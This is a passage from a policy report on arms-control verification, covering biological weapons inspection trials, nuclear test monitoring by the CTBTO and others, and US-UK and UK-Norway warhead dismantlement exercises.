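For the British and Americans, this was partly a success of inspection, because Russia was not telling them the full truth about the Soviet programme and the visits supplied evidence of that. A regime can be informative and still reduce trust if what it reveals is bad. The Russian claims about Vigo are a worse sign, because they look like a false alarm. The arrangement had little protection against false alarms. The parties had not exchanged an agreed baseline for each site, and they had no neutral inspectorate and no settled test of when an ambiguity was resolved, so visitors could read an old fermenter as evidence for whatever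 they already believed. It is unclear how far the Russian teams believed their accusation and how far they wanted something to bargain with.

The visits also reduced support for inspection among American drug companies, an important constituency. Pfizer had opened its plants to help the American government and then faced a weapons accusation. Drug companies later cited this experience when they opposed routine biological inspections.

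### Trial visits and the collapse of the protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would add declarations and visits. Several governments tested visits much as they had for chemicals. The Netherlands and Canada had already held a joint trial at a large vaccine plant. Britain ran practice inspections at home and one with Brazil, and Australia, Austria and the Nordic countries also reported trials. Most concluded that a small team could learn whether a site's work matched its declaration, and that managed access could protect commercial secrets.

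The hosts' reports are fair evidence about confidentiality, because the hosts could see whether they had given away a secret. But like the chemical trials, these trials did not test whether inspectors could detect a violation, so they did less to answer that objection. The United States, whose view would matter most, published no comparable series of its own.

The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft in March 2001. It required declarations from sites such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants, and it provided for random visits to some of them. Visitors had to give two weeks' notice and had no right to take samples, and the host had wide discretion over access. A tougher investigation of a suspect facility needed the approval of an executive council.

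On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He said it would also put national security and confidential business information at risk, and his government feared it would weaken export controls.

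European governments and other supporters replied that the protocol was meant to make activities more transparent and let states pursue suspicions, and that nobody had promised it would detect every violation. They cited the trials as evidence that secrets could be protected. Critics of Washington added that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and then complained that they were weak. That September, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test model of a germ bomb and a small production plant built from commercial parts. The government said the work was defensive and legal, but a declaration and visits might have exposed it.

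The American complaints about weak detection and exposed secrets were hard to satisfy together, because inspections that revealed more about violations would also reveal more secrets. In December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the five-yearly review conference broke up without a final declaration.

### What the current talks have agreed

Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when a review conference created a new working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of the group's seven topics, with others including scientific developments and international assistance. The group decides by consensus.

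In February 2026, CBW Events reported a consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should create an open-ended group on compliance and verification. Delegates still disagreed about what the group should discuss. The United States wanted to limit it to the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include the promise to share technology for peaceful purposes.

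The August session made progress. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed, formally or in private consultations, on 93.5% of the draft report's text, including almost all the points on what future verification talks might cover. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until every state accepts the whole document, and the session adopted only a procedural report. The United States had again questioned the words "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export restrictions as another deep dispute.

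As of late November 2026, the group had adopted no inspection measure, and the convention still had no inspectors. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December. Even if it succeeds, the members will only have agreed to discuss verification further.

### Technology or politics

Vaynman and Volpe's explanation rests on two features of the technology: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can check a limit without seeing much if the uses look different, but they need deeper access if the uses look alike. If the technology is also deeply integrated, that access exposes many unrelated secrets, and the prospects for agreement are worst.

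Chemicals have some clear advantages on the first count:

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for a large attack | Usually tonnes | Often kilograms, which a small seed stock can produce in days |
| Reasons to hold the agent legally | Very few for sarin or VX | Research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests |
| Evidence after a clean-up | Chemical residues can last for years | Steam can kill a culture within hours, though traces of DNA may remain |
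| What a stolen sample reveals | The composition of a product | A living strain that a competitor may be able to grow |

The last row helps explain why drug companies feared sampling more than chemical companies did. A drug company may have spent years developing the strain that makes its product, and a single swab can collect it.

Integration into the civilian economy explains less of the difference, since the chemical industry is also spread throughout the economy, and inspectors visit plants making ordinary products in dozens of countries. This is workable partly because the chemical convention requires little of most of those plants. A one-day visit every few decades, with five days' notice, would not reliably expose a company that made nerve agent for a few weeks. The United States rejected the biological protocol for a weakness similar to one it had accepted for much of the chemical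 industry.

Inspections in Iraq showed that biological inspection can work when inspectors have deep enough access. United Nations inspectors visited the Al Hakam plant from 1991, and Iraq told them it made animal feed. By 1995 they had established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors had in effect used a material balance, but they needed import records, years of access and the backing of the Security Council. No drug company would accept that much scrutiny routinely.

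War on the Rocks points out that the protocol also failed because of ordinary political disputes, including those over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. Chemical companies expected a treaty to restore their reputation and protect their trade, while drug companies expected costs and had the Vigo visit as a warning. Governments also had more to gain from the chemical convention. It banned possession and created inspections together, so a country that accepted visits also gained the destruction of its rivals' stockpiles. The biological ban was already in force, so a state could reject the protocol in 2001 without losing the disarmament that other members had already promised.

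Useful inspections had to be more intrusive in biology than in chemistry because of the technology, and politics made governments less willing to accept the intrusion. The best evidence that politics was a large part of the problem is that the protocol proposed only mild visits. These would have required far less access than the Trilateral Statement had granted in 1992, and several governments had tried similar visits without losing secrets. A different American government might have accepted them, although Russia, China, Iran and others had their own objections. But such visits would have told the members little about a hidden programme, and a protocol that states could accept might have given them the same kind of false assurance that the IAEA got from inspecting Iraq's declared reactors.

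## Nuclear test monitoring: experiments and exercises before a treaty applies

Unlike the biological convention, which is in force but has no inspectors, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 has trained inspectors and a working network of sensors but is not in force. Governments have had to use experiments, rehearsals and other countries' explosions to learn how to monitor nuclear tests, mostly without any right to inspect.

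### Three inspections or seven

An underground explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock sliding past each other. In the early 1960s seismologists could use that difference to tell explosions from earthquakes when the event was strong, but background noise hid the difference in weak events. An American participant in the test-ban talks recalled that the US government would not accept any plan without on-site inspection of suspicious signals, in an account published by the oral-history organisation ADST (2016).

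A hypothetical example shows how the number of inspections affects the chance of visiting the site of a secret test. Suppose a year's records contain 100 unidentified events, one of which is a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 3% chance of visiting it with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. If ten of the 100 events were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious events. Seismologists could calculate such odds, but they could not determine whether the odds were good enough.

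The proposed number of inspections changed considerably before the talks stalled in 1963. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union answered with three. Moscow withdrew that offer in 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", and later returned to two or three. The American figure fell partly because research in 1962 found fewer Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than officials had assumed. The research did not settle the question in Washington, and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections it needed.

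In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson argued that the difference between three and seven inspections a year could not matter much to either country. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April newspaper report in Papers Past, said the American and British ambassadors had proposed a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But the number had become a matter of prestige. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he understood that Washington would agree, and that the demand for more had embarrassed him. The Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* reports that he withdrew the offer on 15 July. The American and British envoys then said they would accept a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspections.

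### Seismologists in Kazakhstan

Scientists outside government were the first to put American instruments near a Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and the American site in Nevada. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from Semipalatinsk, and they later added two more stations.

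The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so the Americans at first measured earthquakes and background noise instead of Soviet explosions. They found that the old, hard rock of Kazakhstan was quiet and carried high-frequency waves a long way. This suggested that stations inside the Soviet Union could detect much smaller explosions than stations abroad. The two groups later set off chemical explosions to calibrate their instruments. The Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* lists a 10-ton TNT explosion in Nevada in April 1988.

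The project was stronger evidence about Soviet willingness to accept monitoring than about detection. It showed that Moscow would allow foreign instruments near Semipalatinsk, at least while there was nothing secret to measure. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the authorities made the Americans switch their equipment off during them.

### One explosion at each site

The official experiment in 1988 concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries had signed in 1974 but neither had ratified. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT), and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit.

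Much of that dispute was about geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from its magnitude *m*:

$$m=a+b\log_{10}Y$$

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the rock, and commonly used ones are 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada and 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would register a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, because the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the wave. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would get about 470 kilotons and wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit. American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

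The White House preferred a method called CORRTEX, which did not depend on waves crossing half the planet:

1. A crew drills a hole for the nuclear device and a second hole about 11 metres away.
2. The visiting team lowers a cable into the second hole and connects it to a recorder on the surface.
3. The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable. Each pulse reflects from the far end, and its return time gives the cable's length.
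4. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, which gets shorter within a few thousandths of a second. For a given type of rock, a larger explosion crushes it faster.

American officials claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of about 1.3 and their seismic estimates to within a factor of about two. At those levels of accuracy, a 150-kiloton test could appear to be anywhere from 115 to 195 kilotons when measured by CORRTEX, and from 75 to 300 when estimated seismically.

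American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They proposed that each side measure one explosion at the other's test site. The foreign ministers signed an agreement to do this in May 1988. Each government also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests, so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas.

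Preparing the experiment required more access than taking the measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that six Soviet scientists had been in Nevada for three earlier American tests that year, while 34 American technicians worked at Semipalatinsk. The newspaper's *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviet hosts let the Americans bring their own drilling rig and bore a hole to their own standards. Captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* mention 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment on its way to the Soviet site.

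The Nevada explosion, called Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions. The governments did not publish official yields, but the press reported figures from both sides' on-site measurements of the Soviet explosion. Those figures and an independent seismic estimate by Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström all fell between about 110 and 125 kilotons.

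### What the experiment changed

In June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield with a cable at the site and record the explosion at three seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock and the hole. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

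Many seismologists thought the experiment unnecessary. Once analysts used the right correction, years of records were consistent with Soviet compliance with the limit, and by 1986 the CIA had adopted a method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that seismic methods could be nearly as precise as the cable if the two countries exchanged calibration data. The cable also couldn't help find a secret test, because it measured only explosions that the host had announced, at holes the host had opened. Some supporters of a complete test ban suspected that the administration insisted on CORRTEX to postpone that ban.

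The timing of the American claims supports the view that the experiment met a political need. On the day of the Soviet explosion, before scientists could have analysed it fully, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). An official in charge of the Nevada site said the only purpose of the $25 million test there was to demonstrate the monitoring.

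But good seismology had not persuaded the Reagan administration or sceptical senators, and two direct measurements gave them a reason to change position. The experiment also helped the seismologists, because they could use an explosion of known yield to work out how strongly the rock at Semipalatinsk transmitted seismic waves. The experiment probably helped seismic monitoring more than it helped the cable method. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, before the protocol took effect, so American inspectors never used their new rights there. Soviet and then Russian teams used theirs at a couple of Nevada tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

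The participants tended to value personal contact more than any procedure. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, said the main result was getting to know American physicists. People who enjoyed a collaboration may overrate it, but the weapons laboratories kept working together through the 1990s. Panda and McKeon now want verification experts to start a similar exchange on AI.

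### A network without a treaty in force

A complete ban needs monitors that can find an explosion nobody has announced. The CTBT therefore provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories:

| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air, and at half of the stations radioactive gases too |
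| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, has still built most of the monitoring network and has sent its data to members for years. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) reports that it had certified 307 of the 337 facilities by February 2026. The last American station, on the Antarctic coast, followed in October, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Each station must operate at least 98% of the time.

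Governments have continued some technical cooperation even as political support has weakened. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia had completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification, and was still sending their data to Vienna. Under New START, by contrast, Russia stopped both the data exchange and the visits. A remote station exposes few secrets, and its host also receives everyone else's data.

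### North Korea's explosions

North Korea gave the network six trials it had not planned. Seismic stations detected all of them, but radioactive evidence was much harder to get:

| Test | Magnitude measured by the network | Radioactive gas the network linked to the test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Xenon in northern Canada, about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Xenon in Japan, 55 days later |
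| January 2016 | 4.8 | Nothing conclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | Nothing conclusive |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | Nothing conclusive |

North Korea's 2006 nuclear test was probably smaller than one kiloton, and the monitoring network was well short of complete, but 22 seismic stations recorded the explosion. Sixty-one stations recorded the second test, and 94 recorded the third. Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion and where it happened, but they cannot by themselves distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Nobody seriously suggested that North Korea had set off thousands of tonnes of conventional explosive, but that uncertainty would matter for a very small explosion.

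North Korea's six nuclear tests were better evidence about the monitoring system than a demonstration, because North Korea did not arrange them to be easy to detect. But six detections in six tests are, taken alone, consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, North Korea announced all six tests and held them at the same known site. A government trying to hide a test would use a smaller explosion, find a cavity that muffled it better, or wait for an earthquake in the region.

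The network's designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world. Floyd says it now detects explosions of about 500 tonnes, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and he told Kommersant that the network's detection threshold will never reach zero.

### Searching for planted evidence

Below that level, the treaty relies on consultation between governments and on visits. If the treaty were in force, any member could ask for an inspection. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve it, a higher barrier than for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Up to 40 inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

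Inspectors would have to arrive quickly. The small aftershocks of an underground test die away within weeks. The radioactive gases xenon-133 and argon-37 can seep out through cracks, but xenon-133 has a half-life of five days and argon-37 has one of 35 days. After a month, about 2% of the xenon and just over half of the argon remain. Inspectors would look for both gases, fly over the area, and survey it for disturbed ground and buried equipment, and in the end they could drill.

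The CTBTO has rehearsed most of this at full scale three times. The first exercise, in September 2008, had about 200 participants and used the old Semipalatinsk test site. The terrain contained the remains of real tests, but the team had only some of its techniques available, and much of its equipment was borrowed.

For the 2014 exercise in Jordan, the planners invented a country called Maridia, which another state accused of conducting a nuclear test. The team used 150 tons of equipment to search land beside the Dead Sea for five weeks (Mackby 2015, *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*). More than 250 experts from about 50 countries took part (Labak, Chiappini and colleagues 2016). Kimball, in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, put the cost at $10.3 million.

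The exercise in Jordan exposed problems that smaller exercises had missed. The teams monitoring aftershocks had practised in Austria and Hungary, and the mountains above the Dead Sea limited their work in ways they had not expected. They also learned that they could not locate a tremor accurately without exact records of each sensor's position. In Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014), Gordon MacLeod, who led the inspectors, compared the 2008 exercise to a drive around the block and the one in Jordan to driving on the Autobahn. John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, gave a preliminary verdict that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and improved on 2008.

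Twelve years passed before the third exercise. The CTBTO first chose Sri Lanka as host for 2025 (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), then moved the exercise to Namibia for 2026. Inspectors would have lost much of their skill without smaller exercises in between. In one 2024 exercise, 40 stand-in inspectors trained with nearly 100 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop.

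The Namibian exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts based in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). Floyd said that other participants played the inspected state and the states requesting the inspection, and that Russian experts took part. The organisation allowed a year to analyse the lessons of the Jordan exercise, so a full evaluation of the Namibian one may take as long.

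Unlike the rehearsals for the INF Treaty and the national trials of chemical inspections, these exercises gave inspectors planted evidence to find. But Floyd told Kommersant that there was no nuclear material on the ground in Namibia. The organisers could bury equipment or imitate an aftershock, but the inspectors had no gas from an actual nuclear explosion to detect, which would be the best evidence in a real case. The colleagues who played the inspected state also had no weapons programme to protect, so nobody could learn from their scripted arguments how much access China or the United States would allow.

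### A weak signal near Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its main test site. China denied it and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the evidence made public was one weak seismic signal, of magnitude 2.75, from a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

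Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, agreed that the mixture of waves was consistent with an explosion but thought a natural event was still possible, because the signal was weak and came from a single station. The CTBTO first said that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, it added in a second statement, CTBTO (2026), that its network had picked up two events 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to determine their cause. The two statements are compatible, but a reader could easily take the first to mean that the network had recorded nothing.

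CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite images that confirmed or disproved the claim. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the seismic records again by comparing wave shapes and set out three possibilities: a test below the network's detection threshold, an event the analysts missed, or no event at all.

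Dando estimated that an ordinary explosion producing this signal would have yielded perhaps tens of tons, but Yeaw alleged that China had muffled the explosion. A large underground cavity can muffle an explosion because the gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it shakes the rock less. The United States measured the effect in Mississippi in 1966, when it set off a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a salt cavity and recorded a signal about 70 times weaker than the same explosion would have produced in solid salt. Dando thought a cavity at Lop Nur could have hidden an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

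American scientists are still working on this weakness. On 30 September 2026 they set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The results could help analysts recognise the signal from such a test. But better instruments may not settle a case where the only public evidence is one faint recording from 2020.

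An inspection soon after the event might have settled the question if the treaty had been in force and China's tunnels had been open to inspectors. But the accusation became public more than five and a half years later, when any xenon or argon had long since decayed. Inspectors would then have had to look for longer-lasting traces underground, probably by drilling, and neither the United States nor China had ratified the treaty that would give inspectors the right to do so.

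Two governments can agree on visits before a treaty applies, as Washington and Moscow did in 1988. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that runs the American test site, offered to discuss letting other nuclear powers bring radiation detectors to experiments there if they opened their own sites in return. No exchange of such visits with China or Russia is publicly known to have followed.

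## Rehearsals of nuclear warhead dismantlement

No treaty has required a government to show inspectors that it has taken a nuclear warhead apart. The INF Treaty let both sides remove the warheads before they destroyed the missiles, and New START limited only deployed warheads. Under a treaty that limited all warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that a particular object was a warhead and that the host had dismantled it, without learning its design. Governments keep warhead designs secret for military reasons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty adds a legal one. If Britain let a Norwegian inspector look inside a British bomb, both countries would break that treaty.

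The United States tested inspections of warhead dismantlement in the 1960s in a programme called Cloud Gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes the official conclusion of 1969 that a demonstration in existing American plants would reveal many design secrets "even at the lowest level of intrusion". *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant 2019), a study of British verification research, reports that the same test also found that inspectors would almost certainly need some design information to be confident that they were watching the dismantlement of a real warhead. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors needed more access than the United States could safely give.

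### One box that both sides must trust

An information barrier is meant to raise that ceiling. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), a joint report by the two governments, describes a fairly simple one. A germanium detector records the energies of gamma rays coming through the wall of a closed container. Each radioactive material gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so an electronic unit can compare the readings with those expected from the declared material. The unit shows a green light if enough of the declared material is present and a red light if not. It then deletes the readings, which could reveal details of the weapon.

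The host has to believe that the box keeps no copy of the readings, and the inspectors have to believe that the host has not rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Either side could remove its own doubts by building the box alone, but that would increase the other's. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together, using ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, and then examine the removed module. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data, which is the one a cheating host would most want to alter.

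Plant considers this a harder problem than detecting nuclear material, and says it has limited the use of such technology in treaties. New START inspectors needed no information barrier when checking that an object was not nuclear, because a non-nuclear object has no warhead design to protect.

Some researchers want to avoid recording the secret at all. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues proposed firing neutrons at a warhead and measuring only how the result differed from the expected one, so that a genuine item would reveal nothing. Two years later, Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed a method that scrambles the measurement physically, without electronics or software that anyone could tamper with. These methods could make the box easier to trust. But they work by comparison, so inspectors still need a first warhead they accept as genuine.

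### Following a warhead through a closed room

An information barrier gives a result for one container at one moment. To connect those moments, inspectors need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the object has been and who could have touched it. In the UK-Norway exercise of 2009 it worked roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors searched the empty dismantlement area with gamma and neutron detectors to make sure that nobody had hidden radioactive material there.
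2. They put seals on the inside of the area. The host supplied the seals and might have had duplicates, so the inspectors added glitter in glue, which sets in a random pattern, and photographed it.
3. The warhead arrived in a closed container, and the information barrier showed green.
4. The host dismantled the warhead out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors checked all the people and equipment going in and out with radiation detectors.
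5. After each stage, the container declared to hold the nuclear core had to show green again. Every other container had to show no radiation on an ordinary detector before it could leave.
6. The inspectors sealed the core's container, searched the area again and checked the seals by switching rapidly between old and new photographs, which makes any change flicker.

A joint American and British report from the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons work, defines dismantlement as separating a warhead's fissile material from its high explosive. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that some fissile material is in the right container. Confirming that none is in the other container is harder, because shielding can block the radiation. Confirming that *all* the fissile material is where it should be is hardest, because inspectors must either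 search everywhere else it might have gone or measure the full amount, and the technology for that measurement is still incomplete.

### Norway plays the nuclear power

Britain and Norway began working together on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007, with VERTIC, a London research organisation, as an independent observer. No nuclear power had done this with a state without nuclear weapons before. To avoid leaking British secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power with ten "Odin" bombs left, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that Torland invited to verify the dismantlement of one bomb. According to Hoibraten (2011), a Norwegian participant, the planners chose a single warhead because it seemed the easiest task. A piece of radioactive cobalt served as the bomb's core.

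The British inspectors toured a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned for about a week in June 2009. Both sides thought they had settled most questions on the first visit, then found they had to negotiate many more details before the inspectors could start. The hosts had too few staff to both guard and help the inspectors, who at times outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles proved almost impossible to seal. The inspectors also could not seal the tools needed for the dismantlement, which the hosts had covered, and a cover could have hidden a container for stolen material. The inspectors later said they should have thought about how the hosts might cheat before rushing to start work.

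Even so, the inspectors reported a high degree of confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that their secrets were safe. According to the joint report, both teams felt this confidence "despite obvious weaknesses in the verification technologies and procedures". The report also says that the teams became friendlier over the week, as often happens in real inspections, and that inspectors should keep some professional distance.

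The information barrier showed green all four times it was used. But the report, like the account of the INF rehearsals, describes no planted violation, so these results do little to reduce the chance of blindness in the updating example. The inspectors also had no way to confirm that the object they started with was an Odin bomb, which the report calls the "initialisation problem". The light turns green when a container holds the right material, even if that material was never part of a bomb. Torland supplied documents on the bomb's history, but a host able to fake the bomb could also forge the documents.

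In December 2010 Britain played Torland and hosted Norwegian inspectors in more realistic conditions. Norwegian participants told Plant that the visit convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were real. Seeing the restrictions first-hand improved understanding between host and inspector, but the two countries were allies, and a rival might have taken the same restrictions for excuses.

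### Mistrust between two allies

The United States and Britain could go further because a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear weapons secrets, so the information would still be protected if an experimental device revealed too much. Their experts began in April 2001 by measuring real British warheads and parts during a dismantlement programme. In June 2005, at a laboratory in California, they measured a set of objects and judged whether the results fitted a set of declarations, contradicted them or were inconclusive, before learning what each object was. This tested detection better than the Norwegian exercise did, because the objects did not always match the declarations. Over several such campaigns, no single technique could confirm everything a host might declare about a warhead. Combining techniques could confirm much more, but with a greater risk of exposing secrets.

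The two countries also held four exercises in working weapons plants:

| Date and place | Task | What proved difficult |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002, Burghfield, England | American visitors toured the plant to prepare for an inspection agreement | Minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise |
| February 2006, Pantex, Texas | British visitors planned how to verify the removal of 200 nuclear cores from one type of weapon | The hosts gave scripted answers, so visitors wondered whether they were talking to real staff |
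| September 2008, Burghfield, two weeks | Monitors followed two types of warhead through dismantlement | A physicist had to stand in for the information barrier, and the teams had to step out of role to settle gaps in the rules |
| November 2011, Burghfield | American monitors followed a realistic mock-up that contained real fissile material | The two sides disagreed about who should check the equipment |

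The first visit drew partly on practice challenge inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so some methods of managed access carried over from chemical plants to nuclear weapons plants. Other methods did not transfer easily even between the two allies, because security officials at Burghfield and Pantex judged measures such as video surveillance differently. The experts had to consider other options.

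*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016), by scientists from the American and British weapons laboratories, describes an exercise between two invented countries. Tachonia (the United States) monitored the dismantlement of a warhead in Avalonia (Britain). The two sides negotiated for about 18 months before the 2011 visit. The teams enclosed the work in a "room within a room", a boundary of cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation detectors.

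The worst friction was over authentication, the monitors' check that a device has not been tampered with. The monitors did not expect to have to explain how they did this or why they rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, because a botched check could lead to a false accusation. The hosts' questions "felt intrusive and controlling" to the monitors, according to the review quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2016). When the monitors rebuffed these questions, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

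Both positions were reasonable. Inspectors who explain every test show a dishonest host how to pass it, but an honest host has good reason to worry about a test it cannot see. The host also does its own check, called certification, to confirm that a device is safe and leaks no secrets. The joint report found that this check conflicts with the inspectors' check. If the inspectors take the device away to examine it, the host can no longer be sure what is in it, and the inspectors cannot be sure after the host has had it.

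One exercise cannot show how often such quarrels would occur, but these arose between close allies with a decade of joint practice and nothing to gain from obstruction. The 1990 dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk began in a similar way. Negotiators could reduce the risk by writing down in advance who checks each device, who may watch and which decisions require an explanation.

### Exercises with more countries

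In 2015 Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its exercise, LETTERPRESS, ran for two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, an English air base that had once held nuclear weapons. The participants used cases and containers from a retired British bomb, the WE177. They rehearsed monitoring the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, which a treaty might require sooner than monitoring their dismantlement.

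*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection team succeeded within the scenario and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. A senior Swedish participant told Plant that they had learned more in those two weeks than in any other two. But by 2019 the four governments had given only general briefings and had not published a detailed report like the one on the Norwegian exercise. Plant saw this as a sign of some tension among them. Without such a report, other countries could learn little from whatever went wrong. The planners had wanted an exercise they could repeat to train inspectors, but Plant thought the cost made that unlikely.

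The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the United States launched in 2015, includes many countries. It divided the dismantlement of a nuclear weapon into 14 steps and first studied the five that cover taking the warhead apart. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that existing ideas for technology and procedures "should make possible" multinational monitoring of dismantlement, though tough challenges remain. This judgement about feasibility was followed by field exercises at Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022.

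France and Germany led the second rehearsal, a five-day exercise with a simulated warhead (Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022)). In the scenario, a fictional nuclear power called Ipindovia, in good standing under its treaty, had invited the inspectors and had received others before. The host team treated the trust from those earlier visits as a reason to be open. This made the week more productive, but the trust was part of the script, and the parties to a real agreement would have to earn it.

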